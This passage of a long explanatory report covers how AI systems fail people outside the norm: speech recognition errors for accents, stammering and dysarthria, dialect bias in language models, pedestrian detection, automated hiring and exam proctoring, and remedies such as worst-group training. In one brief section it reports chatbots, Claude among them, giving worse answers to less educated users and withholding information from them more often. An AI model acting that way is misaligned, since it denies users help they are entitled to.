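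Each hospital could test a program on its own patients before relying on it, but small samples make this difficult. Even with 1,164 X-rays of Black patients, Bissoto and colleagues' estimate of 60% had a margin of error of 6 points. A hospital with a tenth as many X-rays could expect a margin of about 19 points, too wide to detect most of the gaps described here.

### One person's insulin pump

Studies of groups also leave out much of what it is like to depend on a device. Laura Forlano, a design researcher whose body cannot make insulin because she has type 1 diabetes, describes this in *Living in an Algorithmic Error* (2026). From 2018 to 2022 she used a "smart" pump that automatically adjusted her insulin using readings from a sensor under her skin. Her account draws on her notes and the pump's alarm history, but it is one person's testimony and does not show how common her experience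 is.

In July 2019, the pump gave her 286 alerts, or about nine a day. Only 65 concerned an urgent medical problem. The other 221 were for equipment upkeep, such as calibrating the sensor, replacing it or moving the pump closer to it. On the morning of 7 July, she got alerts at 6:06, 7:11 and 8:16 to calibrate the sensor, and another at 8:56 that it had expired.

She writes that the system kept her alive, but that she became afraid to sleep. Researchers usually judge automated pumps by measures such as the share of the day that blood sugar stays within a target range. Someone woken several times a night could score well on that measure. Even if researchers also counted alarms, an average over many users would hide how many she gets.

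Part of the trouble was that the pump treated a blood sugar reading of 80 as normal and 79 as too low, so a one-point difference could make her lose several hours of sleep. No sensor is exact enough to justify such a sharp cutoff. If a person's true level is 80 and the sensor is equally likely to err in either direction, nearly half of its readings will fall below 80 and may set off the alarm. A lower threshold would let her sleep more but would delay the warning on a night when her blood sugar really was falling. How much delay is acceptable depends partly on how badly she needs the sleep, which the sensor does not measure.

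## How well do speech and language systems serve unusual voices, dialects and languages?

Speech recognition turns speech into text for dictation, subtitles, voice assistants and hands-free control of a computer. It is especially useful to people who have trouble typing, but some of them have voices that the software handles badly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, work with text. Both kinds of system can misinterpret what a person says, or interpret it correctly but judge the person by how they speak. Newer models misinterpret people less often, though the improvement is uneven, and there is much weaker evidence that they have become less likely to judge people by how they speak.

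### Counting wrong words

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who asks "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", which has an error rate of 20% because one of the five words is wrong. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has an error rate of 40% because one word is wrong and another is missing. But a voice assistant could probably answer the second version correctly and not the first. The transcripts scored 42% and 90% respectively on a separate measure of preserved meaning.

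The two measures agreed closely across whole systems, so word error rate is a fair guide to overall quality. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds many words that nobody said.

### Accents and dialects

The best-known evidence of a racial gap is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. For 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers, the error rate was above 50%, which could make the transcript useless.

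The gap in error rates between Black and white speakers was just as large when they said identical phrases, which points to pronunciation as the cause. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, since the systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words each group used. Grammar did not seem to explain it either, because text-prediction models predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better overall. Error rates rose with the number of features of African American English in a person's speech. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the rates for white Californians.

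Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, found a smaller gap when all the speakers came from the same region and read from the same word lists. The four commercial systems they tested in 2022 had average error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. These are rough estimates because each group had only four speakers.

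Newer speech recognition models make far fewer errors. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine freely available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading set sentences. Black speakers had the highest word error rate with every model, but that rate fell from 41.6% with the oldest type of model to 8.5% with the most accurate recent one, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from about 15 percentage points to under 6.

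But the ratio of error rates between those groups rose from 1.6 to 3.0, because the recent model's error rate for white speakers was only 2.8%. Errors also fell partly because the oldest model started out poorly on these recordings, which came from mobile phones, while it had learned to transcribe from audiobooks.

A larger model can do worse on an accent than a smaller one. On Indian-accented English, the medium version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 13.2%, and the large version 19.0%. Half of the large model's errors were words it had added. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", a fluent sentence that a reader would have no reason to doubt. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of about 8% on the same accent.

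Silence can also lead these systems to invent text. When Ginjala and colleagues added enough silence to make recordings a quarter longer, the small Whisper model's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones.

Results over several years are less encouraging. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent the systems handled worst on average. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

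The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. With 16 systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could miss a slow improvement. But in one of the two sets that improved, even the best system for Vietnamese-accented English still had an error rate 10 points higher on it than on American English.

One likely reason speech systems serve some people poorly is that developers seldom test them on different accents. Of the 61 English tests that Metzger and colleagues counted in developers' own reports, only 12 took any account of accent. A new system can therefore be much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing. Meta's MMS was built to cover more than 1,000 languages, but its error rate was 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper on one set of sentences read by people whose first language was Nkore,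 a language spoken in Uganda.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) report in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that these errors also made African American users feel "othered". If these users give up on voice assistants, the retraining loop described earlier could widen the gap.

### Age and smaller languages

Metzger and colleagues cite studies from 2007 and 2008 that found speech recognition was worse for children and old people. Recent results are mixed. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, which age group fared worst depended on the type of model. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two commercial voice models, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, differed by 3.2 and 2.5 points between age groups when answering spoken questions. Their accuracy was also about 5 points lower for Mandarin-accented voices than for General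 American ones. But the voices appear to be synthetic, and an artificial old voice may lack the tremor or breathlessness of a real one. Neither this study nor the one by Ginjala and colleagues shows how well these systems understand children as young as four.

The problem is more basic for low-resource languages, which have few recordings or texts for models to learn from. An early version of Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, but only 117,000 of those hours covered its 96 languages other than English, an average of about 1,200 hours each. The smallest languages presumably had far less, which puts them among the rare cases that models learn badly.

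Meta's Omnilingual, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages. But the number of languages a system accepts is a poor guide to its accuracy in any of them, or even in different varieties of English. On unscripted Korean-accented English, Omnilingual's error rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of a system NVIDIA had released four months earlier.

### Stammering

A person who stammers (or stutters) may repeat a word or part of a word, stretch a sound, or get stuck. Whether a transcript should record this depends on its purpose. Someone dictating a letter wants only the intended words, but a speech therapist needs the repetitions too.

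In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 open models on interviews with people who stammer. They scored each model against a transcript of the intended words and against one that included every repetition. NVIDIA's Canary was best on intended words, with an error rate of 13.9%. Another NVIDIA model was best at recording every repetition, with an error rate of 17.2%, but came fifth on intended words, with 27.4%. A clinic that chose its software from only one of these rankings could easily pick the wrong model.

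Canary infers unclear sounds from the surrounding words, which helps it remove repetitions but can also cause mistakes. When one speaker stammered while saying "I had therapy", it produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, while repeated fragments of words caused some of the most. The study did not include fluent speakers, so it cannot show how much of the error rate comes from stammering. Whisper's large model had an error rate of 16% on these interviews and about 2% on clear audiobook recordings, but interviews are harder to transcribe whoever is speaking.

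### The Speech Accessibility Project

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech. It can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. According to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), earlier studies often found word error rates above 30% for moderate dysarthria and above 60% for severe cases.

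The largest public effort to reduce these errors is the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, supported by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In its first study, the Speech Accessibility Project (2024) trained a recogniser on 151 hours of speech from people with Parkinson's disease and reported 30% better accuracy than a model without that training. By the end of September 2025, about 2,000 people had sent in recordings. Outside developers can now use 1,090 hours of recordings from about 1,130 people, and about 65 organisations do so, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*.

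For a public competition in 2025, the project released part of a collection of 415 hours of recordings from 524 people and kept the rest for testing. Without training on these recordings, Whisper had a word error rate of 17.8% on new speakers. The winning team reached 8.1% by further training an existing NVIDIA model on the project's recordings. The scoring rules were somewhat generous, since they capped each recording's error rate at 100% and accepted transcripts with or without repetitions.

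Error rates also varied widely between people. The winner's error rates for speakers with Parkinson's disease averaged 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of them still had very poor transcripts. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the competition's speech.

The second competition tested a very different group, in which only 13 of the 193 speakers had Parkinson's disease. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes one company's entry, which was trained on about 950 hours of the project's speech. The entry's word error rate was 11.7%, compared with 21.5% for the organisers' baseline.

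The company also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech. The table shows the share of characters, rather than words, that a second recogniser got wrong before and after it was trained on impaired speech. It covers only sentences that were not in the training data.

| Whisper's character error rate | Speakers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
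| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Training most helped the speakers who needed it most, but the software still got nearly a third of the characters wrong for about a fifth of the speakers. That error rate was about 16% when the test included sentences that also appeared in the training data, although people in conversation mostly say things that aren't in that data.

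In a separate comparison of 41 speakers, errors remained higher for people with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a history of stroke than for people with Parkinson's disease or ALS, though the samples were small. The project's recordings are in English, and it had not yet specifically recruited people who stammer or are deaf. It cannot take volunteers from Illinois, Texas or Washington because of those states' privacy laws.

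### A model for one voice

Tuning a speech model to one person's recordings can help even if their voice is very different from those in the original training data, because the recordings provide examples of that voice. Similarly, family and friends often learn to understand a voice that strangers cannot follow.

Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy, used a desktop computer to train the speech recognition model Whisper on 765 samples of his own voice, lasting 3 hours and 22 minutes. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, report that the word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4% on 100 new sentences that his colleague wrote and Condado recorded on a different day. When he orders coffee, for example, he now uses a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice about two seconds after he finishes speaking.

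The error rate before tuning was much higher for a German speaker with dysarthria from a brain disease. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) reports that untuned Whisper had an error rate of 128% on this person's speech. After training on 1.4 hours of it, the rate fell to 15.8% on fairy tales read aloud, and training on nearly 100 hours reduced it only to 9.7%. The extra recordings helped more with speech from daily life, where the error rate fell from 38% after 1.4 hours to 16.1% after 22.5 hours and 7.8% after about 90.

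Recording that much was exhausting, and the speaker needed long breaks. Many people may need far less. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) cites earlier work in which most participants reached usable accuracy with three or four minutes of speech. Starting with a model already trained on other people with dysarthria also helps. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025), such a model did better with 128 recordings of a new speaker than an ordinary model with 256. Someone whose illness is progressing may have to record again as their voice changes and speaking takes more effort.

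### Imperfect English and worse answers

Typing to a chatbot avoids the problems of speech recognition, but the quality of the writing can affect the answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate real chatbot requests from Chinese into English of varying quality. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 models whose parameters anyone can download, and another model graded the answers.

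The answers rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but requests with thin content, weak organisation or a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. The requests' writing was rated on four-point scales for measures such as spelling and vocabulary. For each step up one of these scales, the answer's score rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Making the model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. If every step counts equally, going from the worst to the best level on the most influential measure adds 0.42 points, about as much as making the model 100 times larger.

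A human reader would also answer some of these requests poorly, since the lowest level for content means vague or off-topic ideas. The effect of spelling and punctuation is more worrying, because it was also among the larger ones, even though the meaning is often clear despite the mistakes. Better grammar made less difference and, among requests with similar meanings, was associated with slightly worse answers. The grades are also uncertain, because the grading model's scores correlated only moderately with those of human judges (0.55).

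A user's apparent background can also affect the quality of the answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 gave worse answers to users with less education or weaker English, especially foreign users with little formal education. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users, which is hard to explain as a failure to understand them. Developers have since replaced all three models, and Zhou and colleagues tested only open ones, so neither study measures how well the leading commercial models of late 2026 serve these users.

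### Understood, but judged

Researchers can test a model for prejudice against a dialect by giving it the same message in two forms, such as "he's a pastor" and "he a pastor", and asking it about the writer of each. Since both forms mean the same thing, a consistent difference in the model's judgments comes from the dialect.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Hofmann and colleagues used dialect to test language models for hidden racism. The models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged them negatively when dialect was the only clue to race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training apparently taught the models to avoid openly racist statements without removing the associations behind them.

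Later work suggests that training on human preferences may add to the problem. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers, to steer a language model towards the ones people prefer. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a study in which reward models were 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English and often scored them lower. The dialect also makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections of training data.

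Dialect bias in language models extends beyond American dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared models' housing-related judgments for standard American English with those for African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias linked both to race and to the prestige of the language variety.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more dialect bias when a model compared texts directly than when it judged them one at a time. Software that ranks applicants for a job or a flat may make such comparisons. The experiment measured stereotypes rather than decisions, so the effect on who gets the job or the flat is still unknown.

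These results also mean that more accurate speech recognition can have a drawback for dialect speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites evidence that recognisers miss the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "she be working", which means that she usually works. Writing "she is working" instead changes the meaning. A more accurate system keeps the speaker's words, but if a language model then assesses the transcript, the dialect may count against the speaker.

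## Why are disabled people so often outside the norm, on the street, at work and in exams?

Recordings of impaired speech have helped speech recognition partly because researchers could recruit people whose speech was impaired in similar ways. "Disabled" is a much broader category that includes deaf people, wheelchair users and people with severe anxiety. About a billion people, or 15% of the world's population, are disabled, according to Whittaker and colleagues, but they have little in common that a program could learn.

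Treviranus develops this argument in an appendix to the *DSAP Supplemental Report on the Sidewalk Labs Digital Innovation Appendix (DIA)* (2020), by Waterfront Toronto's Digital Strategy Advisory Panel, of which she was a member. She writes that the only thing disabled people share is being different from the average. They also differ from each other, so in many datasets each is "a minority of one". A diagnosis leaves out many of these differences. A designer who knows that someone is blind still doesn't know whether that person reads Braille, how much sight they have left or whether they could once see. Treviranus concludes that decisions based on population data would be biased against disabled people even if every group were fairly represented and the labels contained no prejudice. She calls this statistical discrimination, a term economists use more narrowly for judging a person by the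 average of their group.

Many rare conditions can together affect a large number of people. If 1,000 conditions each affect one person in 50,000, and nobody has more than one, together they affect 2% of the population. A developer who collects many more examples of one of them does nothing for people with the other 999.

Putting all disabled people into one group also makes testing unreliable, as Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*. Their example is an online test that people cannot complete using only a keyboard. This causes no difficulty for most wheelchair users. If few of the disabled applicants rely on a keyboard, the overall pass rate for disabled applicants may look almost normal.

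These sources are not independent. Treviranus is one of Trewin's co-authors, and Whittaker and colleagues thank Treviranus for her edits and rely on her wheelchair test.

Treviranus's argument is strongest against systems that need a category for each kind of person. A flexible model can learn from images or sound without diagnostic labels, and a few hours of recordings were enough to adapt a speech recogniser to one man's voice. How well this answers the argument depends on the system's task.

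### Pedestrians that cars may not recognise

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to Whittaker and colleagues, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between "other", vehicle and bicycle. They ask whether it would have had the same trouble classifying people in wheelchairs.

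The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, also found that the software ignored an object's earlier movements whenever its classification changed. It therefore kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the car's path. Training on more pictures of people pushing bicycles might have kept the classification stable, but the software would not have needed them if it had tracked her movement regardless of the classification. A car that detects a person can avoid hitting them without knowing what kind of person they are.

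Developers have had little data for checking whether cars detect people using mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out that an older collection of more than 17,000 images covers only indoor scenes such as hospitals. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers and used the images to compare seven detection programs. Their nine categories distinguish someone walking with a walker from someone resting on it, and someone pushing an empty wheelchair from someone pushing an occupied one. Such targeted data should help many people, but these categories would still label Treviranus's friend simply as a wheelchair user, without recording that she travels backwards.

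Wheelchairs vary in frame, propulsion and appearance. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 photographs to test whether software could tell types of wheelchair apart, so that automated vehicles could accommodate them (*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*). The image models, trained on other photographs, did well on clear pictures but worse on heavily blurred ones.

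Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on people in different poses and found that hiding the lower-body joints reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. Wheelchair users may be harder to detect because a parked car or the wheelchair's frame can hide their legs, but the study did not test this.

The evidence is clearer for children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors by age, gender and skin tone and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. In tests of automatic brakes by the American Automobile Association (AAA), cars hit a child-sized dummy 89% of the time, according to CarAdvice's *Pedestrian detection systems "don't work when needed most"*. But the dummy darted out from between two parked cars, and AAA didn't test an adult dummy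 the same way, so the result doesn't show how much the dummy's size mattered and how much the late warning did.

The other scenarios in AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) involved adults on foot. Its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) looked at darkness and high-visibility clothing. Neither study shows how the brakes respond to a wheelchair user.

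### What Waymo's safety record leaves out

Results from real roads are much more encouraging overall. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure comes from the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles.

An average like this could hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, five of them involving wheelchair users, and Waymo's cars had 180, ten of them involving wheelchair users. Waymo's cars would still have had 82% fewer injury crashes overall, but twice as many involving wheelchair users.

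There is no evidence that this has happened, and the cars may well be safer for wheelchair users too, because human drivers have a poor record. In 2015, the researchers John Kraemer and Connor Benton estimated that American wheelchair users were about a third more likely than other pedestrians to die in road crashes. But no operator appears to publish separate crash results for disabled pedestrians. If there are too few such crashes to calculate a reliable rate, an operator could report near misses or tests on a closed track.

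### Kerb ramps and personal barriers

Software can also help disabled people plan a route, if it has data on where the barriers are. Many wheelchair users need kerb ramps, the short slopes between pavement and road. In *Outlier Bias*, Deitz (2023) used two models to detect them in nine American cities. Accuracy varied from place to place and reached 88% at best, and the errors Deitz examined closely had no clear pattern. Deitz thinks more data and larger models would help only somewhat.

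Even 88% accuracy is not much use for a whole journey, because one missing ramp may force a wheelchair user to turn back. If a route depends on ten ramps and the errors are independent, the software classifies all ten correctly only 28% of the time (0.88^10).

Even a perfect map of ramps and obstacles would not show everyone whether they could get past. In their study of route planners, *Using Computer Simulations to Investigate the Potential Performance*, Kirkham and Tannert (2021) point out that the effect of a barrier varies greatly with a person's disability and circumstances. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) uses a survey in which 135 people looked at photographs of pavement barriers and said whether they could pass with the mobility aid they use. Manual wheelchair users were divided over one obstacle that cane users largely agreed about. If a group is evenly split, a route planner that gives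 everyone in it the same answer will be wrong for half of them.

This supports Treviranus's objection to categories. The paper's proposed system addresses that objection by using a few of each user's own answers to adjust its predictions for that person, so it does not have to assume that all wheelchair users are alike. This suits a route planner, which a person chooses and can correct, but a car approaching a stranger at a crossing has no such answers to use.

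### Automated job interviews

A self-driving car only has to avoid hitting an unusual person, but interview software may treat how someone looks or speaks as evidence of how well they would do a job, so being unusual can count directly against them.

Whittaker and colleagues describe how software from HireVue, an American company, analysed job applicants' facial movements, tone of voice and speech patterns in recorded interviews in 2019. Employers helped to build a model of a successful worker from staff they had rewarded and promoted, and the software recommended whom to interview next. The report quotes Jim Fruchterman and Joan Mellea, who wrote that this method "massively discriminates" against people whose disabilities affect their face or voice, such as stroke survivors. They inferred this from how the product worked, since they did not have rejection rates for disabled applicants.

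Whittaker and colleagues add that no scientific evidence connects facial features or tone of voice with competence at work. If so, training the software on thousands of stroke survivors would not solve the problem, because it would still be measuring features with no known link to competence. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, but it went on assessing what applicants said.

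In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. The complaint alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in an automated video interview, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue replied that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in the interview. The two sides disagree about whether an algorithm scored her, and the complaint alone does not settle the question.

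Trewin and colleagues describe other ways hiring software could go wrong. A model trained on a company's current staff may reject the first applicant who uses a sign language interpreter. Software that times an online test may penalise someone who answers through a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud. These scenarios come from a workshop of 40 researchers and disability advocates and are not documented cases.

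Human recruiters also discriminate against disabled applicants. Trewin and colleagues cite a field study in which job applications that mentioned a disability received 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although the disability was unlikely to affect the work. An automated interview could therefore be unfair to disabled applicants and still be fairer than the recruiter it replaced. To find out whether it is, an employer would have to compare how each treats similar applicants.

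### Remote exams

Exam-monitoring software uses students' webcams to detect and report possible cheating, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. It can flag innocent behaviour or fail to find a student's face.

Robin Pocornie, a black student at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, complained that the exam-monitoring program Proctorio had trouble detecting her face and that she had to shine a lamp on it during exams. In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, which left the university to prove otherwise. In October 2023, the institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against her by using the software, but had done so in the way it handled her complaint. The ruling covered only her case and does not establish that the software works equally well on all skin tones.

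The evidence of a racial pattern in flags is better. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) examined the records of 357 students on biology courses at an American university. The software, a different program from the one in Pocornie's case, flagged students with darker skin for review significantly more often than students with lighter skin, and was especially likely to flag women with the darkest skin.

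Evidence about unusual movement is weaker and consists mainly of complaints. In December 2020, US senators wrote to three exam-monitoring companies about problems affecting students of colour and disabled students. The complaints are plausible because a student with a tic may move constantly and a blind student may never look at the screen.

Suppose 1,000 students take an exam honestly, and 50 of them have a disability that affects how they move. If monitoring software flags half of these 50 and 4% of the rest, it wrongly flags 25 disabled students and 38 others. Disabled students are then 5% of the class but about 40% of those wrongly flagged. Training the software on more examples of tics might teach it to ignore them, but it might then also miss a student who kept glancing at hidden notes. Someone who knows the student has to judge, and the harm depends largely on whether they do so before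 or after the student is accused.

### Sidewalk Toronto

A student can at least dispute a flag, but someone who lives in a "smart" district may never learn which automated decisions affect her. This was one of Treviranus's concerns about Quayside, a district on Toronto's waterfront that Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, proposed to fill with sensors and digital services.

Sidewalk Labs approached her centre in the spring of 2018, and the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Ideas for an Inclusive Quayside* (2018) describes early talks about running design workshops with disabled people. The centre reported hearing that connected technology could help disabled people get around and communicate, but was risky when combined with data-gathering and algorithms that neglect unusual ways of moving. In its *Draft 1 Accessibility Principles*, Sidewalk Labs said it wanted to credit and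 pay the disabled people whose ideas it used, and that it still had much to learn.

Sidewalk Labs published its plan of more than 1,500 pages in June 2019. More than six weeks later, only the overview volume was available in an accessible format, as the city's advisers noted in their *DSAP Preliminary Commentary and Questions* (2019). The company posted accessible versions of all the volumes in September.

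That autumn, Treviranus's centre evaluated the plan through its We Count project. Seven people with experience of disability or other exclusion recorded their daily lives, and the team turned their stories into 76 questions. One contributor had broken his arm because a bus moved off before he sat down, and he wanted a signal to tell the driver when he was seated. We Count's *A Bottom-up Evaluation of the Master Innovation and Development Plan* (2019) found that the plan fully supported 14 of the concerns, partially supported 45 and did not support 17. Seven people cannot represent a city, but their questions were more specific than a general promise of accessibility.

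Treviranus's 2020 appendix deals with the data. Sidewalk Labs had tested cameras in its exhibition space that sorted what they recorded into people, bicycles and other vehicles. She asked how they would classify someone who cannot sit upright and travels lying on a motorised platform, and whether they would count a very short adult as a child. If wheelchair users could not get into part of the district, the cameras would record none there, and planners might conclude that nobody needed a ramp.

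She also asked what would happen to people whose needs are expensive. Charging households for the energy they use or the waste they throw away could penalise someone who depends on medical equipment. A perfectly accurate sensor would not prevent this, because the unfairness would come from the pricing rule.

Treviranus recommended that cities compare people and machines on their pattern of errors as well as their overall error rate. In *The Importance of Peripheral Vision*, she argues that planning first for people on the margins also costs less in the long run, but she gives no figures.

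Nobody could test these objections in practice, because Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing the pandemic's economic uncertainty. *Get Smart?!*, Shade's review of three books on smart cities, dates the project from 2017 to 2020.

### The privacy cost of being rare

Sidewalk Labs planned to protect privacy by removing identifying details as soon as its sensors collected data. Treviranus replied that this does not protect people who are highly unusual, such as the only person in a building who uses a specialised wheelchair.

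An observer usually needs several facts to identify someone, but one can be enough if the person is very unusual. Picking one person out of a district of 5,000 means halving the number of candidates about 12 times, since 2^12 is 4,096. Knowing the person's sex halves it once. Knowing a trait shared by one person in 100 is equivalent to between six and seven halvings, and a trait shared by one in 5,000 may identify the person immediately.

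Replacing "motorised platform" with "vehicle" would make such a person harder to trace. But like the k-anonymity rule described earlier, it would remove the details that planners need. Treviranus adds that disabled people give up privacy when they ask for an exception, such as more time at a crossing, because the request identifies them.

Outsiders can learn about unusual people from a trained model even if the company never shares the training data. Feldman measures memorisation by how much more often a model gets an example right after training on it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a certain person's record was in the training data. If that person is unusual, the model might be right about her 90% of the time with her record and 20% without it, so a correct answer raises the chance to 82% (0.9 ÷ 1.1). For a typical person, the model might be right 95% of the time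 with the record and 94% without it, so a correct answer barely changes the chance. If all the training data came from patients with one disease, an outsider who learned that someone's record was included would also learn her diagnosis.

The examples that would most improve a model for rare people are therefore often the riskiest to contribute. Trewin and colleagues note that disabled people are also particularly vulnerable to the misuse of their data. They say it may be acceptable for software to detect a stammer so it can switch to a better speech recogniser, but warn that using the same detector to assess a job applicant could be illegal. The concern has some basis, since Whittaker and colleagues report that HireVue held a patent on a system for identifying disabled people from their speech and mannerisms. The patent does not show that the company used the method, but people deciding whether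 to donate voice recordings have reason to ask who else might use them.

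## What reduces these failures, and what does each remedy cost?

Collecting more training examples helps only some of the people these systems fail. Developers can also change the training objective, adjust a decision threshold, or let the system decline to answer, and the service's operator can offer a fallback. Each of these remedies has drawbacks, and none works for everyone.

### Training for the worst-served group

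Instead of minimising the average error, developers can train a model to minimise the error of whichever group it serves worst:

best model = the one with the smallest value of max(error of group 1, error of group 2, …)

At the pedestrian light described earlier, 95% of people need 10 seconds and 5% need 20. This rule gives everyone 15 seconds, because the squared error is then 25 for both groups. Slow walkers are 5 seconds short instead of 9.5, and the average squared error rises from 4.75 to 25.

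Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on tasks where a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In one set of photographs, waterbirds nearly always appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model can therefore score well on average by relying on the background.

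At first the method made little difference on two of the three tasks. The networks had memorised almost every training example, so their training error was close to zero for every group and the method had no worst group to favour. The method worked when the researchers also stopped training early.

| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | New method: average | New method: worst group |
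|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The gains for the worst group came with a drop of 1 to 4 points in average accuracy. Stopping training early without the new method was much worse for rare cases, cutting worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 60% to 6.7%. This fits Feldman's argument that models have to memorise such cases.

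Every training example also needs a group label. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), the proposed method, which needs neither labels nor retraining, raised worst-group accuracy on the hair task from 43% to 54%, while methods that use labels reached 81% to 89%. Estimating the groups may be a reasonable substitute for labels. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), a method that estimated the groups in five collections of tabular data averaged 72.6% for the worst group, about a point less than the same method with true labels.

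Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. The methods helped with some kinds of difference between training and use but not others, and raising worst-group accuracy could lower other measures, such as how often a positive prediction is right. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes six comparisons of Sagawa and colleagues' method with ordinary training. For the worst group, the method scored 0.2 to 1.1 points lower in five comparisons and 1.7 points higher in one. Sagawa and colleagues probably saw better results because they chose tasks with a strong misleading clue and defined their groups by it.

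The method depends heavily on the choice of groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which it failed because the groups did not match the misleading clue. The method also assumes that members of a group will look the same in use as they did in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that most methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species changed within the smallest group of birds. Making "wheelchair users" a group would also do little for Treviranus's friend.

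### When a gap closes because someone does worse

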